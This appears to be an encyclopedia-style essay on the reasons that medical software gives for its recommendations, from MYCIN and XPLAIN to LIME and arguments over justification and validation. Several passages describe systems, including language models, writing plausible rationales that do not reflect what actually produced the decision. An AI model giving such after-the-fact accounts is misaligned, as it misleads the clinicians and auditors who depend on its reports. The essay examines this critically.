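# Giving reasons for automated medical recommendations and actions

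## Who asks a medical system for reasons, and why

Medical software recommends diagnoses, drug doses and treatments, and in a few places it carries out the treatment step itself. A rationale is the set of reasons that the software, or the people who run it, give for a particular recommendation or action. It may describe how the software arrived at its output, argue that the output is good medicine, or do both. The subject is nearly as old as medical artificial intelligence. In the early 1970s, the Stanford group that built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections, gave it a command for displaying the rule behind each of its questions. Reasons have since become harder to supply, because much medical software no longer works through steps that a person could read, and some of it acts before any clinician has seen the case.

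### A renewal that software withholds

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man asks an automated service to renew his lisinopril, a blood pressure drug in the ACE inhibitor class. He also takes spironolactone, and his last blood test showed a potassium level of 5.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The service withholds the renewal and refers him to a clinician.

The refusal rests on ordinary medicine. North Bristol NHS Trust's *Hyperkalaemia in primary care*, a protocol for use outside hospital in England, gives the normal potassium range as 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L and classes 5.5 to 5.9 as mildly high. Spironolactone makes the kidneys excrete less potassium, and *Hyperkalemia in Diabetes Mellitus Setting* notes that it causes high potassium more often in patients who also take an ACE inhibitor. Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, carries some risk by itself. In one trial cited in *Management of hyperkalemia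 during treatment with mineralocorticoid receptor blockers*, 3.6% of patients on lisinopril developed high potassium, a larger share than on either of two other blood pressure drugs. Doctors worry about high potassium because it can disturb the heart's rhythm and cause sudden death, as *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* explains.

It is less clear what to do about a potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L. For patients with kidney disease and diabetes, the Polish Society of Nephrology's position statement, *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, suggests reducing or stopping such drugs above 5.5 mmol/L, testing again and possibly resuming at a lower dose, advice it labels expert opinion. The North Bristol protocol calls for a repeat test within three days if the result was unexpected, and for a search for causes in the patient's drugs and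 diet. A clinician might therefore reduce or stop the spironolactone and keep the lisinopril, or find that the blood sample was faulty. The service can only renew the prescription or refer the patient.

In a Utah pilot for prescription renewals, software passed 28% of requests to a physician, some of them because the patient needed new laboratory work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

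### Advising, preparing and acting

How much a rationale matters depends on what the software is allowed to do. Much medical software only shows a clinician a recommendation or a warning, and the clinician decides and writes the order. This is the usual meaning of clinical decision support. Other software fills in the prescription or referral and queues it for a clinician's signature. Software can also send the prescription or change the dose without a clinician approving that case first. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) labels these arrangements A1, A2 and A3 respectively, on a scale that runs from plain information (A0) to software that manages a patient over time and adapts as it goes (A4).

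*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) treats the step from advice to a prepared order as a change in kind, even though a clinician still decides. It recommends that researchers judge such systems on the quality of the supervised action rather than the answer. An order that needs only a signature is easier to accept than to rewrite, so the clinician has less reason to study the rationale beside it. When software acts alone, the rationale may go unread until after the prescription has gone out. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, therefore recommends human oversight before irreversible actions and warns against a nominal sign-off at the end.

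A single product can move from one arrangement to another. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams in Utah. At first, a physician has to review each prescription before the pharmacy gets it. Once 100 patients have gone through this stage, the software sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them weekly until it has served another 400. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. Largely for this reason, Liu and Liu label a task within a particular workflow rather than a product. Their approach also shows that the refusal in the lisinopril case is itself an action that no clinician approved, and the man goes without his renewal until someone picks up the referral.

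Medical software still rarely acts without a clinician reviewing each decision. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 8,532 AI trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. Language models sorted most of the records, so the figures are approximate. In 3,368 of the trials, software gives recommendations within clinical work. In 184, it adjusts treatment without that review, and 125 of those concern glucose control in diabetes. Another of the 184 compares software that controls the sedative during surgical abortions with experienced anaesthesiologists doing the same job. Most of these systems depend on a continuous signal, such as glucose or depth of sedation, that soon reveals a wrong dose. Prescription renewal has no such signal. The man's potassium result is a single reading, and a mistaken renewal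 might go unnoticed until his next blood test, so checking the renewal depends more on the stated reasons.

### What each kind of system can report about itself

MYCIN belongs to the oldest kind of system, in which experts write the rules by hand. Each question it asked a physician came from the rule it was testing, so displaying that rule gave the actual reason for the question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that the command for displaying the rule began as a debugging aid and printed it in LISP, a programming language. The team then added an English translation, and later replaced the command with two others, WHY and HOW. A physician could type WHY repeatedly to follow the chain of reasoning up to the program's main goal, or HOW to follow its other branches down. The rules linked conditions to conclusions but left out the physiology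 connecting them, so a reader who did not already know why a rule made sense could not learn it from MYCIN. Rules of this kind are still in everyday use. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the example of software that flags low potassium when a clinician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug.

Statistical classifiers learn from past cases how to sort new ones, and typically return a category with a probability. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose software estimates an 87% chance of cancer from a lung scan and provides a heat map of the regions that most influenced the estimate. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist cannot answer, because the map shows which regions mattered but not how the software interpreted them. A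 person can read a small classifier, such as a short decision tree, directly, but for a large neural network, developers often add a second program that approximates the first. One such program, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case and shows how much each feature counts in the simple model. The result is a post hoc rationale, meaning one that a person or program constructs after the output is fixed. As a reason for caution, Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, cites a study in which three networks each predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with over 82% accuracy, yet LIME picked out partly different brain regions for each. Nobody knows whether the networks or LIME caused the difference.

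A large language model, an AI system trained on text, writes its recommendation and its rationale in the same ordinary prose. A model asked why it withheld the lisinopril will probably produce a clear paragraph about potassium, whether or not the potassium result drove the decision, because medical text is full of such paragraphs. Some models write out reasoning steps before they answer, but this does not prove that the answer depended on those steps. The term plausibility refers to how convincing a rationale sounds to its reader, whatever the real cause of the output. Language models are very good at writing plausible rationales. The rules that MYCIN printed in English were much less polished, but they were the rules the program had used.

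Products can also combine these kinds of system. A renewal service might have a language model question the patient while a fixed rule checks the laboratory result. If the rule refused the renewal, the model's explanation would describe a decision that the rule had made.

### The people who ask

The paper *Artificial intelligence explainability* groups people who want explanations by why and when they want them. Regulators and service providers ask before a system goes into use, accident investigators ask after something has gone wrong, and clinicians and patients ask at the time of the decision.

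Clinicians ask for reasons so that they can check a recommendation. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, and MYCIN's builders gave this as a reason for the program to explain its advice. The 200 physicians they surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program. Checking also guards against automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias leads to errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion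 was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not transfer directly to a working clinic. The review also raises the concern that fluent text from language models may make the bias worse, though none of its studies tested this.

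Patients have other uses for reasons. The man with the high potassium has to decide whether to follow up on the referral, go elsewhere or accept the delay, and he may want to object. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* discusses Ploug and Holm's proposal to tie explanation to the right to contest a decision. They argue that a patient should be told how the system uses personal data, what biases it may have, how well it performs and how large a part it played in the decision. European law gives patients some basis for such requests. But Ankolekar points out that a clinician's involvement, which is meant to protect the patient, can weaken the patient's legal claim to an explanation, because the General Data Protection Regulation's safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing.

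Hospitals and regulators care less about one man's lisinopril than about how the service handles patients overall. An auditor would ask whether it refers every patient whose potassium is that high, how many prescriptions it renewed by mistake, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* lists system safety as a particular priority of regulators, and productivity and organisational workflow as priorities of healthcare administrators. Developers want to find faults. The computer scientist Gorry argued in 1973 that a program must identify its steps and the facts it used so that an expert can correct them. The MYCIN group credited this argument with shaping its work.

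The MYCIN chapter lists five reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These purposes can conflict. A hospital that has bought a product has some interest in rationales that persuade its staff, but a clinician who has to catch its mistakes needs rationales that make them easy to see, and these may be less persuasive.

### Three rationales for one refusal

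The service could give its reason for withholding the lisinopril in one line:

> We have not renewed your lisinopril because your last potassium result was too high; a clinician will contact you.

It could give a paragraph:

> We have not renewed your lisinopril. Your last blood test showed a potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L, above the normal limit of 5.3. Lisinopril and spironolactone, which you also take, can both raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. We have sent your request to a clinician, who may repeat the test and may change either medicine. Ask the clinician or a pharmacist today whether to keep taking the tablets you have left. If you faint, feel very weak or notice an irregular heartbeat, get emergency help.

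Or it could give a full trace:

A system receives a request to renew lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for a patient whose record also lists spironolactone. The patient's latest potassium result is 5.8 mmol/L, with no repeat test on record. The system directs patients to emergency care if potassium is 6.5 or above, so that rule does not apply, but another rule prevents it from renewing an ACE inhibitor when potassium is above 5.5. It therefore withholds the renewal, refers the case to a clinician and suggests a repeat test within three days. The referral names spironolactone because it also raises potassium. The system has not checked whether the blood sample was faulty, nor has it checked the patient's diet or current symptoms.

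The single line is true and gives the man a rough idea of his situation. But it doesn't explain what to do with the tablets still in the box, which may be what he most urgently needs to know. The paragraph covers that and names the second drug, so he could ask a sensible question about it. If he reads it, the paragraph is probably the best of the three for him.

A clinician who picks up the referral could also work from the paragraph, but would get more from the two lines of the trace showing that no one has repeated the test or ruled out a faulty sample. Either fact could change the decision, and neither appears in the shorter versions. The rest of the trace is of little use to a busy clinician who knows the pharmacology, but it shows the developer which rule fired. It also matters to the auditor, who would want to know where the thresholds came from. A British service might have taken them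 from the Renal Association's *Hyperkalaemia Algorithm in Community* (2020), which divides patients into bands at 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 mmol/L and lists the medicines to review. The auditor would also want to know the version, because UKKA's *Management of Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (2026) updated the British guideline in July.

A clinician cannot tell from the trace's length, detail or wording whether to believe it. The eight lines can be a log of what the program did, in order, if the service runs on hand-written rules, but if a language model made the decision, the same lines, including the rules they cite, could be a rationale written after the fact.

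## Explaining what a system did and justifying what it recommends

If the trace in the lisinopril case is a genuine log of the service applying its rule about potassium above 5.5, the man can find out from it how the service reached its decision. He still does not know why the limit should be 5.5, or why refusing the tablets above that limit is good medicine. An explanation describes how a system arrived at its output, while a justification gives reasons why the output is medically or ethically right, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. People often use the two words interchangeably. Swartout (1981) separated them in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* after finding that a program for which he had written explanation routines could explain its outputs but hardly ever justify them.

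### A program that printed its steps without its reasons

The program was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built at MIT in the 1970s. Digitalis, a group of heart drugs, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. One danger is that it increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. High calcium and low potassium in the blood also increase automaticity, so a patient with either needs less digitalis. The Advisor asked the physician about such factors and lowered the dose to match.

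Swartout's routines translated the Advisor's code into English. A physician who wanted to know how the program handled calcium got a list of steps. If calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set the reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. The list of steps was accurate because the routines generated it from the code, but it did not mention automaticity or fibrillation. A physician who typed "why?" when the program prompted for the calcium level learned only that it was checking sensitivity to calcium as part of checking sensitivities in general, which was a step towards beginning therapy.

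The programmers knew the medical reason for lowering the dose when calcium was high, but they wrote only the resulting rule into the program because the program could run without the reason. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One of them asked why they would want to reduce the dose temporarily. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. His routines could not have produced that answer. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyse the transcripts, but the trials show that users wanted medical reasons as well as steps.

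Leaving out the reasons also made a mistake harder to find. The Advisor treated myxedema, a severe form of underactive thyroid, as another condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and it printed that it had set the factor for this to 0.67. Swartout later concluded that thyroid trouble mostly acts by slowing the kidneys' removal of the drug. The printed steps matched the code, but a cardiologist could not have spotted the error in them because they included no claim about the heart or the kidneys.

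Swartout rejected canned text, which would have meant attaching a ready-made sentence about automaticity to the calcium step, partly because the programmer would have to foresee every question. A programmer can also change the code and forget to change the sentence, and the program would then print a reason for something it no longer did.

### How XPLAIN kept the medical reasons

Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of why it wrote each part. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes the resulting system, which he used to rewrite major portions of the Advisor.

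XPLAIN starts from a domain model, a collection of medical facts, mostly about causes. For example, more digitalis, high calcium and low potassium all increase automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The model contains no advice about what to do. Swartout compares it to what medical students learn in class in their first two years.

The advice is in the domain principles, which resemble what students pick up later by watching experienced doctors. The principle for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

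- The goal is to anticipate toxicity from a drug.
- The domain rationale is a pattern to look for among the facts, namely a finding in the patient that can cause a dangerous change which the drug can cause too.
- The prototype method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and to maintain it otherwise.

The principle mentions neither digitalis nor calcium, so a developer could use it for another drug by supplying different facts.

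An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, combines the facts and the principles. It first breaks the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both fit because each, like digitalis, increases automaticity and can lead to fibrillation. The Writer fills in the method once for each finding, which produces one instruction to reduce digitalis if calcium is high and another if potassium is low.

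It must also determine how to adjust the dose for a patient with both findings. It uses the domain model to check that neither finding causes the other, because if one did, the program would reduce the dose twice for one problem. It also checks that their effects are additive. Both conditions hold, so it places the two reductions one after the other. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a fraction, because repeated subtraction could take the dose below zero. If each finding called for a factor of 0.75, a patient with both would receive 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the usual dose.

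As it works, the Writer saves a tree called the refinement structure, which links each goal to the smaller goals beneath it, along with the principles and facts it used. The tree runs from "administer digitalis" at the top down to operations such as multiplication at the bottom.

The last component, the English generator, turns parts of the tree into answers. Suppose the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?". The generator finds the current step in the tree and prints the goal above it, anticipating digitalis toxicity. Then it finds the principle that put the step there and prints the pattern with the facts filled in: low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it prints the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks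 why the program is asking for the calcium level, the generator gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity to potassium.

These answers justify lowering the dose by giving medical reasons for it. They are also true explanations, because the Writer produced the instruction from those same reasons. For the answers to be both, someone had to state every relevant fact and principle beforehand, and the justifications went no deeper than those statements. XPLAIN took its facts about causes as given. The developer typed in any numerical weights the program needed, so XPLAIN could give a reason for lowering the dose but not for the particular number.

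A neural network trained on past cases has a worse problem than the old Advisor. The Advisor's programmers could have supplied the missing reason if someone had asked them, but a network can learn that some feature of a patient predicts a bad outcome without anyone ever knowing why.

### Rules that experts could not always defend

The rules that MYCIN cited had the same gap. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN lists what it has established about the organism and displays rule 37. Under this rule, those facts and an infection caught outside hospital are strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up rule 3, which uses the family to identify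 the organism. When the physician asks HOW it established two of its facts, MYCIN cites rule 27 for one and the physician's own input for the other. At first, MYCIN could not give even these explanations for its choice of drugs, because the programmers had written that part directly in LISP, with no rules to cite.

The consultation shows exactly why MYCIN asked about the hospital, but gives no reason to think that infections caught in hospital differ from others. Scott and colleagues thought printing a rule was enough if the rule adequately showed why the program had taken an action. Clancey, a member of the team, came to think that the rules often did not show this. He joined the project in January 1975, and he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that by April he had written an essay on why one short rule was so hard to understand.

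Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician needs to know this reason to see when to break the rule, for instance if a child is likely to die without the drug.

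When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others gave reasons, but so slowly and tentatively that they had plainly not been using them. This complicates Swartout's account, in which the programmer knew the reason and left it out, because sometimes the expert had no reason to give.

A justification can also be wrong when the advice is right. Teachers long told medical students to think of bacteria eating glucose to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that account, though Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. By 1993 Clancey no longer regarded the reasons behind a rule as objective proof that it was correct. He called them post hoc design rationales, which help later readers interpret why someone wrote the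 rule and help them improve it.

### The distinction applied to opaque systems

Recent work on AI makes the same distinction in terms from moral philosophy. A motivating reason is one that moved somebody to act, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to know whether he has the disease explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

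Babic and colleagues argue that programs such as LIME are meant to give a motivating reason but don't, because the simple model they fit afterwards did not make the decision. They also deny that LIME's output is a normative reason, since a technical approximation does not reliably track moral considerations. They want people to argue directly for the decision. In one of their examples, an algorithm has placed a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Someone justifying his place would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he could expect to live with it. They might also rule out race and religion as considerations, whatever the consequences. This justification does not depend on how the algorithm computed his place.

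Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argued in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that black-box systems lack justifiability, which for them includes the patient's ability to see that a treatment fits his or her values. A hypothetical design called Justifiable AI is meant to provide this justifiability. A black-box system makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant medicine and ethics, writes an argument for it. Supporters of the design accept that the argument need not match how the black box reached its recommendation. Babic and colleagues accept that justifications may come after the decision, but they doubt that a machine should write them, because facts alone cannot determine which values should prevail. Savulescu co-wrote both papers, so the idea's supporters have not settled who should justify the recommendations.

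The idea also appears in policy advice. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends that authorities state that they may evaluate unexplainable health AI tools by their justifiability instead. However, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026) that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its AI Act explicitly requires a justification.

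Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as a factual account of what happened in the decision process, and a justification as reasons that the person affected could accept as legitimate. They sort both into four models, which might apply to the lisinopril refusal as follows.

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The potassium result, 5.8, was above the programmed limit of 5.5. | Scientific evidence on potassium and heart rhythm supports the limit. |
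| Norm-oriented | The developers took the limit from a particular guideline. | The refusal complies with a guideline, whether or not the developers used it. |
| Expressive | The developers preferred needless referrals to missed cases of high potassium. | The man would himself accept a delay to avoid a dangerous heart rhythm. |
| Communicative | Staff answer the man's questions until he understands how the service decided. | Staff hear his objections, such as a more recent normal result, and defend or change the decision. |

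In the norm-oriented row, the explanation must include the guideline that the developers actually followed, while the justification can rest on one that none of them had read. Tajouri and colleagues recognise that this invites abuse. They imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, a respectable aim that may conceal a wish to exclude poorer applicants.

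### The argument for putting justification first

Knowing how a system reached a decision does not by itself show whether the decision is right. Software often relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. One American program allocated extra care by predicting each patient's medical costs, which it used as a proxy for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. A person could know every step of the cost calculation and still have to work out whether cost was a fair basis for allocating care. But knowing that the program predicted cost helped the researchers see what to check, and they could hardly have traced the fault without it.

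Supporters also claim that people can trust a system without understanding it. Babic and colleagues cite paracetamol, which doctors and patients have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. They add that understanding can destroy trust. In their example, a transparent and otherwise fair program for organ donation cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, and anyone who learned this would trust the program less. The example shows that transparency does not guarantee trust. It is also a good argument for transparency, because people should distrust that program, and a well-written justification of one patient's place in the queue would never have mentioned the car. People came to trust paracetamol mainly through testing and long use, so its case does not show that a justification can replace an explanation.

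The claim about fairness and the right to object is more contested. Babic and colleagues compare a justification to a judge's written opinion. An appeals court examines whether the stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. Likewise, they argue, a patient who contests a decision has to show that it was wrong, and the software's inner workings have no bearing on that. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, reports a similar view, that health justice has always required good reasons and opportunities to challenge them, but never full transparency about how medical tools work. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues instead that procedural fairness in allocating medical resources requires explainability.

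A service that treated similar patients differently would test the claim. It might, for example, withhold lisinopril when potassium is above 5.5 for patients of one clinic but only above 6.0 for patients of another. British guidance has used both limits, so someone could defend either, and a clinician who sees one case at a time will notice nothing odd. Supporters of justifiability reply that an auditor can compare the justifications across many patients. That would work if each justification included the limit, but if the only reason given was that potassium was too high, the auditor would have to compare the decisions themselves. The court analogy also has an exception. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so a judge's actual reasons sometimes count.

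The remaining claim is that a justification can safely come after the decision, because readers can judge it on its merits. An argument for a wrong recommendation must contain a false statement or a bad inference, and an expert might catch it. A sound argument may help the expert notice something he or she had overlooked. Both benefits depend on a reader with the time and skill to check the argument. The second model in Justifiable AI writes an argument for whatever recommendation it receives, and supporters acknowledge that some arguments for bad recommendations will persuade people who should have rejected them.

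They also assume that a person makes the final decision. If a clinician reads the argument, agrees with it and acts on it, its reasons become the real reasons for the treatment, even if the software reached the recommendation another way. When a service withholds a renewal by itself, no one has adopted the stated reasons, so the decision rests on whatever process produced the software's output. The case for putting justification first is therefore much stronger for advice that a competent clinician reads before deciding than for software that acts alone.

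### Two versions of the refusal

In one version of the lisinopril case, the man's potassium is 5.2, which is within the normal range, but a developer has mistyped the limit as 5.0. The service withholds the renewal and reports that 5.2 is above its limit of 5.0. This explanation is true but does not justify withholding the drug. It is still useful, because a pharmacist who knows the normal range will see at once that the limit is wrong. A model instructed to justify the refusal would probably have written about the dangers of high potassium in patients who take lisinopril with spironolactone, and the error might have gone unnoticed for longer.

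Even with the limit corrected and the result of 5.8 restored, the explanation does not justify refusing the lisinopril. The risk to the man's heart is a reason to do something about his potassium, but a clinician might stop the spironolactone instead. To justify the refusal, the people who run the service would have to argue that a referral is safer than, for example, a one-week renewal with a repeat test, even though some patients will run out of tablets while they wait. Because that argument is about how to design the service, one man's potassium level is not enough to settle it.

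In the other version, the man's potassium is 5.8 but has no effect on the decision. A black-box model withholds the renewal because it has learned that clinicians often turned down men of his age who asked for renewals late. A second model then generates a paragraph from his record about potassium, spironolactone and the heartbeat. Every sentence in the paragraph is true, and a clinician who checks it agrees that someone should see the man before he gets more tablets. He loses very little, because he needed the referral and now has a sound reason to follow it up.

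Next, a 45-year-old woman with a potassium level of 6.2 requests a lisinopril renewal on time, and the service approves it. Staff who had read the man's paragraph would have expected a refusal, because it suggested that the service took potassium into account. An audit of renewals might eventually reveal the problem. To find it from the man's case alone, staff would have had to learn what caused the service to refuse him, for instance by lowering the potassium value in a copy of his record and checking whether the service still refused.

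## Whether a proven track record can take the place of reasons

A clinic that buys a renewal service might prefer a trial showing that the service almost never renews a prescription it should have withheld to investigating its decisions one at a time. Such a trial is a form of validation, which means testing a system's accuracy, or its effect on patients, without examining how it works. If the results were good enough, the clinic might see no need to ask why the service refused the man with a potassium level of 5.8 or approved the woman with 6.2. It would accept an occasional mistake, as it does with drugs.

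Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View: a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output if the device has met medicine's usual safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. Holm defends the opposing Explanation View, on which the clinician is justified only if she is also offered a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the device produced that output.

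The two views conflict over a well-tested device that gives no explanations, but both could be wrong. A clinician might need more than a trial result, but she might need a fresh blood sample or a talk with the patient rather than an explanation of how the software works.

### The case for relying on validation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still not certain why it helps. Supporters of the Validation View ask why software should meet a standard that these drugs would have failed.

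They add that trials are better evidence than explanations, which have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the chest muscle as well as the breast, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer. They stopped a large trial in high-risk people early because those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than the control group.

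Holm also answers a third argument, that post hoc rationales are a poor guide to how the software reached its output. Heat maps leave an "interpretability gap", because a radiologist who cannot tell what the software detected in the highlighted area will probably assume it was whatever she finds important. A rationale constructed afterwards may also differ from the actual basis for the output. Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something. The ideal gas law leaves out much of how real gases behave, yet it helps people understand them. But scientists have tested the gas law extensively, and Holm accepts that programs for explaining AI have yet to meet that standard.

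Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that using a second program to explain the first does not remove the need for trust. A clinician who relies on a heat map has to trust the program that drew it, which may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma would rather judge software by its reliability, a position they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a black-box system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in believing that a dose is correct because the system reliably produces correct doses. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that the results are not quirks of the model, from the record of similar systems in use, and from expert judgement.

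Durán and Jongsma defend only half of the Validation View, because they think reliability justifies believing a result but not acting on it. Software might reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, since the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups accept the estimate and put safety first, but they still disagree about treatment, so Durán and Jongsma want people to make the decision.

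### What a trial leaves out

The comparison with drugs overlooks that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can say why this patient should have it, even though she cannot say exactly how it works. A clinician using opaque software may not know why it recommended a particular treatment for a particular patient.

Supporters could reply that a trial can test the whole policy of following the software. If patients did better when their doctors followed it, that is a reason to follow it in the next case. This is a good reply where such trials exist, but few do. Software that examines the retina is one of the most studied uses of medical AI, yet *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence for it concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

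Accurate predictions can still lead to harmful decisions. Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, and that it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. The usual answer is that hospitals should use software only for tasks on which it has been tested, and nobody had tested the network for that decision. This is sound, but it means that validation justifies less than the word suggests. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

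A trial also reports averages, so a test that catches 87% of cases overall may catch far fewer in a group that the trial barely included. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* replies that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the study, just as she would with a drug trial. She needs to know whom the developers studied, not why the software produced a particular output. This comparison works for age or kidney disease, which are in the patient's record, but less well when nobody knows which differences between patients affect the software. Reliability can also depend on the hospital. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

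Even if the patient closely resembles those in the trial, the patient's data may be wrong. Blood cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium, so a healthy man's result can be alarmingly high. A trial shows how well the system handled the bad samples it received, but a clinician can't use it to determine whether this sample is bad. If the rationale cites the potassium result of 5.8, she at least knows which number to check.

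Performance can also drift after the trial as patients, equipment and treatment habits change. The best remedy is to keep auditing the system, and explanations of single cases are a poor substitute. But an audit works only if someone eventually finds out the right answer. If a service wrongly refuses a renewal, the record may show only a referral and not the mistake.

A system's accuracy does not show whether its recommendation fits the patient's values. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will do better than the alternatives. Holm concludes that decisions doctors and patients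 should make together require an explanation as well as validation, but accepts that accuracy alone may sometimes justify deferring to a system.

Durán and Jongsma blame such problems on the lack of choice rather than on opacity. They want the system to offer several suitable treatments, and the doctor to explain what each would mean for the patient rather than how the algorithm works. This would solve much of the problem, but the woman still needs to know what the ranking measures, because a list ordered by expected years of life may be wrong for someone who cares more about avoiding major surgery.

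### Whether the clinician fills the gap

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. Its main objection is that many arguments for explainability rest on a confusion between using AI and letting it decide alone. A clinician who receives a black-box recommendation also has the patient's history, an examination and other tests, and can disagree with the software. The review compares the recommendation to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors consult them and depart from them when they see fit. The comparison is a little generous to the software, because a guideline states its conditions in words, so a doctor can notice that it doesn't cover a second drug her patient is taking.

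The review also points out that doctors already treat people whose illness has no known cause, and that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. But a doctor who cannot name the cause can usually say what she has ruled out, and an opaque program may not be able to do even that.

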